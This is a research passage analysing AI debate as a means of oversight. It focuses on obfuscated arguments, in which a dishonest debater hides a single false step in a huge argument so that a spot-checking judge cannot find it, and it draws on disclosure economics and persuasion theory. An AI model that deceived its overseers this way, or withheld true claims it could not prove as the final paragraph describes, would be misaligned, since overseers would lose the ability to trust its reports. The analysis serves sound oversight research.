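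A complaint that a claim is unsupported may be true even when the claim is correct. Suppose a critic faces the argument with 1,024 leaves and says that nobody has supported leaf 612. The checker will uphold this complaint because it is true, but it will also uphold the same complaint against an honest argument whose 1,024 leaves are all sound. Similarly, a critic can truthfully say that the radiologist has given no reasons for a correct diagnosis.

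Suppose the critic says that leaf 612 is false. The checker can't tell whether it is, so the rules need a default for unchecked objections, just as they need one for unchecked claims. If such objections count against the author, any critic can defeat a sound argument by calling one of its leaves false. If they count against the critic, an honest critic who knows that the conclusion is wrong can only guess which leaf is false. Even if it gains a point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess, it loses about 0.998 points per guess on average. It does better to say nothing, and the judge accepts the false conclusion.

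The honest critic could instead say that it knows there is an error somewhere but can't find it. Because this complaint names no specific fault, the checker would class it with the invented ones. Shao and colleagues could discard proofs with inconclusive assessments because they only needed enough clear cases to train on, but a judge who has to rule on a particular question can't discard it.

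## Can a penalty tell obfuscation from an honest hard claim?

Checking an objection works when it names a fault that the judge can see. It doesn't work for leaf 612 of the 1,024-leaf argument, because nobody in the debate knows whether that leaf is false. A better-designed penalty might seem to get around this, but there is a simple argument that none can, with one exception:

1. An honest argument that is hard to check looks the same to the judge as an obfuscated one, unless a check lands on a false leaf.
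2. If 20 checks land on a false leaf in only 2% of debates, no way of scoring those debates can make the judge accept honest arguments more than 2 percentage points more often than obfuscated ones.
3. A penalty therefore only trades false acceptances for false rejections, unless it changes what debaters choose to say.

The 2-point limit follows from arithmetic. It is less certain that honest and obfuscated arguments look alike, and less clear how far a penalty can change what debaters say.

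### Why the gap can't exceed two points

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 pairs of debates, one debate in each pair is about an argument with 1,024 sound leaves, and the other is about an argument that looks identical but has one false leaf in a random place. Within each pair, the debaters say the same things and the judge checks the same 20 leaves.

In about 9,805 of the 10,000 pairs, the judge never reaches the false leaf. The two transcripts are then identical, so any rule based on the transcript treats both arguments the same way. Only the other 195 pairs can get different verdicts, and even if the judge gets all of those right, it accepts sound arguments only 1.95 percentage points more often than flawed ones.

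It makes no difference whether the rule deducts points, demands more evidence or relies on an AI judge with years of training. The table shows a few rules.

| What the judge does after 20 checks with no error found | Sound arguments accepted | Arguments with one false leaf accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 100% | 98.0% | 2.0 |
| Accepts, but wrongly faults 1% of sound leaves | 81.8% | 80.2% | 1.6 |
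| Accepts half the time | 50% | 49.0% | 1.0 |
| Accepts one time in ten | 10% | 9.8% | 0.2 |
| Rejects | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Under every rule, the share of sound arguments that the judge rejects and the share of flawed ones that it accepts add up to at least 98%. A harsher penalty makes the judge accept fewer flawed arguments, but it raises the share of sound arguments rejected by about the same amount.

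Li and colleagues proved a lower bound on questions that generalizes this limit. It applies even to a judge who sees the whole argument, chooses each check based on earlier results, can question the debater without limit and has an honest opponent's help. With m checks, d rounds of splitting and a sensitivity of at least ρ at every split, the gap is at most m/ρ^d for the worst placement of errors. Here that bound is 20/1,024.

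A false leaf is most likely to be missed where this particular judge looks least. A liar who doesn't know which leaf is false can't put it there, but doesn't need to, because a false leaf in a random place is equally likely to be missed whichever 20 leaves the judge checks.

The limit depends heavily on the size of the argument. This table applies it to arguments in which every leaf has to be right.

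| Leaves in the argument | Largest possible gap with 20 checks | Largest possible gap with 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 points | 100 points |
| 64 | 31 points | 100 points |
| 256 | 7.8 points | 39 points |
| 1,024 | 2.0 points | 9.8 points |

Running five debates instead of one helps only because the judge checks 100 leaves instead of 20.

### Two arguments about RSA-2048

The limit holds only if the judge learns nothing about a leaf except by checking it. A judge might instead notice that obfuscated arguments look suspicious. Barnes and Christiano tested this idea on RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. The debaters disagree about whether it is prime.

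The honest debater can show that the number is composite without finding its factors. If a number n is prime and larger than 2, then 2^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For example, 2^90 leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 91, so 91 is not prime, although the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. The honest debater runs a test like this on RSA-2048 and defends it with two claims, that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies any number that fails the test is composite.

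The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, picks a number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. For this X, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is about equally likely to lie on either side.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one. A debater who could always tell which side of X the smaller factor was on could find it with about a thousand such answers, and so factor the number. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint, that some step in the honest proof must be wrong but it is impossible to say which. If the debate continues down either argument, the judge ends up with a small claim that one debater calls certain and the other calls very probably true. That claim is always true in the honest argument and almost always true in the dishonest one.

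Even so, a judge has good grounds for telling these two arguments apart, including their length. A reader of the post asked why the judge couldn't verify every step of the honest argument. The theorem about remainders has a proof of less than a page, so 20 checks might cover all of it, but no feasible number of checks would cover the search for factors.

The other reason is that an error in the honest proof would be much easier to find. Suppose the opponent would find a mistake in the primality proof 95% of the time if there were one. A judge who starts at even odds and hears of no mistake should then be about 95% confident in the proof. If the opponent would find a flaw in the argument about factors only 2% of the time, a judge who hears of no flaw should be 50.5% confident in that argument. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because judges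 could learn to ban arguments that depend on a hopeless search.

### Honest arguments in physics

They thought realistic cases were harder. They drew dishonest arguments about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string as trees of subquestions, and found no easy way to find the mistake without reading every claim. At the early branches, they could not tell which half contained it. In a comment on the post, a reader noted that the honest debater in the ball argument had doubted every part equally. Someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have done the same.

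Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but honest arguments can have both. A dishonest argument does not reflect how the debater arrived at the belief, but often an honest one doesn't either, because the debater reached the answer through shortcuts and intuitions that the judge can't follow. Dishonest arguments are also long, complicated and dependent on many steps, as honest ones can be.

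For comparison, Barnes and Christiano wrote out the partial trees of honest arguments where judges needed such high confidence at the leaves. The two sides' estimates at those leaves were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. For a question called "Three bergs", it took more than 20 claims to bring just one branch down to a leaf. They expected the honest debater to lose if the judge ruled on one of the claims in that tree. To fix this, the debater would have to reorganize that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including the buoyancy of air.

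A dishonest critic can also make an honest argument look unlikely by raising only a small doubt about each claim. Suppose the argument has 60 claims that all have to be right, and the critic says that each has a 4% chance of being wrong. If the doubts are independent, the whole argument has less than a 9% chance of being right by the critic's estimate. To reject that estimate, the judge has to tell a claim that is 96% likely from one that is nearly certain, in a subject the judge doesn't know.

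A physicist may still find the dishonest argument suspicious. The reader who commented on the ball suggested that the debaters should then debate whether the argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected the reasons for suspicion to be hard to defend. A physicist might know only from long experience that one approach to a problem tends to get messy and another tends to stay clean. If the judge can't check that experience, the accusation of obfuscation is also hard to check.

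Experts can also misjudge how easy an error would be to find. Barnes and Christiano point out that people have believed incorrect proofs for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was short enough for any mathematician to read in full, but no one found the flaw for eleven years. The theorem itself was true, so it would also have been a mistake to reject everything that rested on the flawed proof.

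The claim that honest and obfuscated arguments look alike is false for some arguments and plausible for many others. It is least plausible where people know how hard a search is, as in parts of mathematics, and most plausible where the debaters' reasons come from experience.

### When everyone can prove the truth

The 2-point limit applies only to debates that look the same, so it does not apply if a penalty makes honest debaters add proofs that liars can't supply. Economists have studied a version of this question for decades by asking when sellers who know the quality of their goods will reveal it.

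*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can say as little as they like, but can't lie. If a label says "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and gotten a higher price. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Knowing this, even a seller with no competitors reveals the exact number.

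Paul Milgrom reached a similar result in the same year, and economists call the process *unravelling*. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) states its condition, that the sender can prove any true claim. In a debate that met this condition, every true claim would come with a proof, so counting unproved claims as false would never penalize an honest debater.

Grossman's result assumes that buyers can check a statement without effort or expense, and that they know the seller has the information. It therefore doesn't cover facts that are hard to explain. Grossman's example is a doctor who has contributed to research on ulcers. A patient might need four years of medical school to understand the contribution, and the doctor can't just say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" instead, because nobody can verify that. The radiologist who can't explain a diagnosis is in the same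 position.

Even easily proved facts may stay hidden if the verdict is only yes or no. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies a receiver who has only a few possible actions. Suppose boxes of 30 and 80 apples are equally common, and a buyer will pay a fixed price for any box expected to hold at least 50. A box labelled "at least 30" holds 55 on average, so the buyer takes it. A seller with 80 apples gains nothing by proving it, which lets a seller with 30 use the same label.

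The same could happen in a debate with a simple verdict. A debater with strong proof has no reason to present more than it needs to win, so a debater with a weaker case can present the same amount. Scoring debaters by the probability the judge assigns to their answers, as in the human debates about science fiction stories, avoids this because any extra proof that persuades the judge raises the score.

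### When some honest debaters have no proof

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers sometimes withhold forecasts that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One reason is that investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with a bad one can stay silent and be taken for one who has none. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) describes this as imitation, in which senders with poor evidence withhold it to look like better senders who have no evidence. Unravelling then fails because investors can't conclude from silence that a manager is hiding a bad forecast.

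Honest debaters who know something true but have no proof of it are like the managers without forecasts. Liars can pass for these debaters, so how much the judge can infer from a missing proof depends on how many honest debaters are in this position.

Suppose half of all claims are true, nobody can prove a false claim, and debaters prove every true claim they can. The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims.

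| True claims that debaters can prove | Proved | True but unproved | False | Chance that an unproved claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0% |
| 95% | 475 | 25 | 500 | 5% |
| 70% | 350 | 150 | 500 | 23% |
| 10% | 50 | 450 | 500 | 47% |

Suppose half of 1,000 claims are true. If debaters can prove 70% of the true claims, a missing proof is a strong warning that a claim is false, and a judge who rejects unproved claims makes 150 mistakes. If they can prove only 10%, a missing proof lowers the chance that a claim is true only from 50% to 47%. The judge then makes 450 mistakes, slightly fewer than the 500 that come from accepting every claim.

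The answer also depends on how many claims are true to begin with. If 80% are true and debaters can prove 10% of those, an unproved claim is true 78% of the time. Rejecting all unproved claims then leads to 720 mistakes per 1,000 claims, compared with 200 for accepting them all.

To choose a sensible default, developers therefore need to know how often a capable, honest debater could support a true claim of a given kind. They could estimate this on questions with known answers, but the estimate may be too high for harder questions. Short proofs are common in grade-school mathematics and probably rare for medical images or long-range forecasts.

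### How a fine can produce more proofs

In the table, debaters either could or could not prove a claim, and a fine would have changed nothing. In practice, proof is often possible but tedious. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) covers both situations with one model, in which each sender has a disclosure cost that the audience can't see. If the cost is zero for everyone, the model reduces to Grossman's. If it is either zero or infinite, the model reduces to Dye's. Between these extremes, senders disclose when the benefit exceeds their own cost, and a penalty for silence has the same effect as lowering everyone's cost.

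A simplified version shows how much a penalty could achieve. Suppose again that half of all claims are true. The judge gives 1 point for a proved claim, and gives an unproved claim points equal to its probability of being true. Proving a true claim takes a debater effort worth between 0 and 2 points, with every amount in that range equally likely. Nobody can prove a false claim.

A debater offers a proof when the extra points outweigh the effort. As debaters prove more of their true claims, the remaining unproved claims are less likely to be true, so they are worth less. The two effects balance when debaters prove 29% of true claims, at which point 41% of unproved claims are true.

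If the judge deducts 0.3 points for each unproved claim, debaters prove 48% of true claims, and 34% of unproved claims are true. A judge who accepts only proved claims then accepts 19 percentage points more of the true claims than without the penalty, and still accepts no false ones. This is a much larger improvement than any rescoring of unproved 1,024-leaf arguments could achieve, because the penalty leads debaters to give the judge new evidence.

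The penalty also leads some honest debaters to spend up to 0.96 points of effort on a proof, where previously they stopped at 0.59. The 52% of true claims that remain unproved lose 0.3 points, as the false ones do. If the penalty rose above a third of a point, an unproved claim would score below zero, and a debater who was free to withdraw it would do so, whether or not it was true.

The benefit depends on how many honest debaters are close to finding a proof worth the effort. In Dye's case there are none, because those who can prove a claim can do so without effort and already do, so the penalty falls only on those who can't. In the 1,024-leaf argument, a complete proof may be tedious but possible. With a million leaves, few debaters would write one out to avoid any reasonable penalty.

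Bertomeu and colleagues found evidence in companies' earnings forecasts that disclosure costs vary. Managers often volunteered bad news, which the classical disclosure models would rule out, and the estimated costs were high on average and differed widely. No comparable estimate exists for AI debaters. The closest evidence is the legibility tax in OpenAI's experiment, which suggests that proving a claim can be difficult even when a short proof exists.

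### The best rule with a single check

A judge can sometimes reduce mistakes without fines by letting the speaker influence what it checks. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, worked out when this helps. In their model, the speaker always wants the listener to say yes, and the listener can check at most one of two facts and can punish a lie only by refusing the request.

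One of their examples is an employer who wants to hire a worker only if the worker did well in both of two previous jobs, but has time to call only one of the former employers. Suppose that half of all workers did well in each job, independently of the other. A quarter did well in both, half in exactly one, and a quarter in neither. The employer could use any of these rules:

- Hire nobody. The employer wrongly turns down every worker who did well in both jobs, so 25% of decisions are mistakes.
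- Ask for a report on both jobs, call one former employer at random, and hire if the call confirms the report. All good workers get the job. So do half of those with one bad job, who claim that both went well, and again 25% of decisions are mistakes.
- Let the worker choose which employer to call. Everyone with one bad job picks the good one and gets hired, so 50% of decisions are mistakes.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can have an error rate below 25%. A worker with one bad job can say whatever the fully qualified worker says, and passes unless the employer calls about the bad job. A single call can't catch both a worker whose first job was bad and one whose second job was bad. The chances of a mistake on these two workers and on the fully qualified one therefore add up to at least 1 under any rule. The employer makes all the mistakes on good workers by hiring nobody, or all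 of them on flawed workers by calling about a job at random.

An obfuscated argument has the same structure on a larger scale, because the conclusion fails if any one part fails. With 1,024 parts and 20 checks, the flawed cases pass about 98% as often as the sound one, whichever rule the judge uses. In the two-job problem, the employer can keep mistakes to at most a third of decisions, however many applicants are qualified, by choosing between hiring nobody and making random calls. For this argument, the same choice guarantees only that mistakes stay below about 49.5%.

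The speaker helps more when strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. Suppose each of two facts has a score between 0 and 1, every score is equally likely, and the speaker's request is justified if the scores add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker does best by checking one score and accepting if it is at least 0.5, and is wrong 25% of the time. If the speaker must show one score of at least two thirds, mistakes fall to about 17%, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better. The speaker knows which score is higher, so the listener learns something from which one the speaker shows.

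An evidence requirement in a debate can show the judge where a case is strongest, because the debater has to present one strong, checkable piece of support. This helps when several separate reasons support the conclusion. But in a long chain of reasoning, the judge learns nothing about the weakest link from seeing the strongest, and in an obfuscated argument the debater doesn't know which link is weakest.

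A judge would also have no reason to abandon these rules halfway through. Glazer and Rubinstein show that following the optimal rule is still in the listener's interest after the speaker has chosen the best reply, but audits work only if the regulator commits to them in advance.

### What makes separation possible

A penalty can separate honest debaters from liars only if they differ in something the judge can observe. The arguments and models above show two ways this can happen.

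Fines and audits depend on support being easier for the honest debater to provide than for the dishonest one. This can be true when the support is a quotation that matches the text of a story, a timetable with no clashes, or a majority of independent studies.

Support for a claim can come after the verdict as well as before it. Grossman also considered products whose quality is too complicated to describe, such as the workmanship of a car. A seller can't prove that the car is well built but can promise to pay for breakdowns. Bad cars break down more often, so this promise costs the seller of a good car less, and buyers become suspicious of anyone who offers less than a full warranty.

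Debaters could give warranties on claims that later evidence will test. Suppose a radiologist's diagnosis earns 1 point if the judge accepts it, and a biopsy next month will contradict a right diagnosis 5% of the time and a wrong one 95% of the time. The debater agrees to lose a stake if the biopsy contradicts the diagnosis. With a stake of 5 points, an honest debater expects to lose 0.25 points and a liar 4.75. Any stake between about 1.05 and 20 points would attract the honest debater and deter the liar, without either having to give reasons. A warranty can't be used for the 1,024-leaf argument if nobody will ever observe a consequence of its conclusion.

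If the opponent can be expected to find any flaw in an argument, a failure to find one counts in the argument's favour. Barnes and Christiano include this in their definition of the problem, in which obfuscated arguments are hard to tell from honest ones only when the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent could show a flaw if there were one. They say this may happen because the opponent couldn't in fact find the flaw, because the honest debater doesn't know whether the opponent could, or because the debater knows it from experience that the judge can't check.

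If the opponent exposes a real flaw with probability r, and defeats a sound argument with a baseless complaint with probability s, the judge's acceptance rate is r − s higher for sound arguments than for flawed ones. At r = 90% and s = 10%, the gap is 80 percentage points. In the 1,024-leaf argument with 20 guesses, r is about 2%, and a critic who learns to make persuasive false complaints can easily push s above 2%. The judge would then accept flawed arguments more often than sound ones.

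Developers could try to estimate r for a type of argument by planting errors in sound arguments and counting how many a fresh copy of the opponent finds. The planted errors would have to be as hard to notice as natural ones. In the 1,024-leaf argument, reversing a random leaf would be a poor test, because each leaf is almost certainly true, so its opposite would look almost certainly false. The opponent would spot nearly every reversed leaf and still be unable to find the original error.

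If r is low for a type of argument, a judge can reject all arguments of that type, including the honest ones. A rule against long searches where no expert could spot a mistake would exclude the dishonest argument about RSA-2048 and keep the primality proof. The same rule might exclude both sides' arguments in the physics problems.

### Choosing between the two mistakes

A penalty that can't tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones may still be useful when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose an unchecked claim has probability q of being true. Accepting it is a mistake with probability 1 − q, and rejecting it is a mistake with probability q. Rejecting it is better when accepting a false claim is more than q/(1 − q) times as bad as rejecting a true one.

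| Type of claim | Chance that it is true | Reject if a false acceptance costs more than this many times a false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved, when debaters can prove 70% of true claims | 23% | 0.3 |
| Unproved, when debaters can prove 10% of true claims | 47% | 0.9 |
| A 1,024-leaf argument after 20 clean checks, from even odds | 50.5% | 1.02 |
| A hidden computation of a type that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 4 |

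If an AI agent asks to change the control software at a water treatment plant and defends the change with a 1,024-leaf argument, the plant should refuse, because poisoning the water would be far worse than keeping the old software for another month. But if the agent is choosing which of 500 molecules a laboratory should test next, the laboratory should usually accept its suggestion, even though the argument is no easier to check. Accepting a bad suggestion wastes one test, while rejecting a good one might lose a drug.

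Glazer and Rubinstein point out that their results still hold if the listener weighs the two mistakes differently. In the example of the two jobs, an employer who considers hiring a bad worker twice as serious as missing a good one should hire nobody, and an employer with the opposite view should make the random call, though neither rule is better at identifying good workers.

Rejecting a claim can also mean sending it for a slower check. If a false acceptance loses 10 points, a false rejection loses 1, and the claim is equally likely to be true or false, accepting loses 5 points on average and rejecting loses 0.5. Reading the full argument would be better than either if it settled whether the claim is true and lost only 0.2 points.

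Rejecting a true warning can do more harm than accepting a false one. Barnes and Christiano want debate to help people learn what a model knows, including any consequences of its plans that people would not like. Suppose a debater says that a proposed plan would cause an accident but can't prove it. Ignoring a true warning might do 100 times as much harm as heeding a false one, so the judge should act on the warning if it has more than about a 1% chance of being true. Under a flat penalty for unproved claims, the judge would ignore it. A safer rule would count an unproved claim that a plan is safe as false, but treat an unproved warning as grounds for a further check. Critics could abuse this rule by raising warnings about every plan, so developers would also have to limit the number of warnings or penalize those that later prove baseless.

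A penalty that lowers the reward for honest and obfuscated arguments equally during training gives a model no reason to prefer either, but it does give the model a reason to prefer answers it can prove. If the model can choose what to say, it will learn to leave out true claims it can't prove, and a developer who wants it to report them would need to reward them in some other way.
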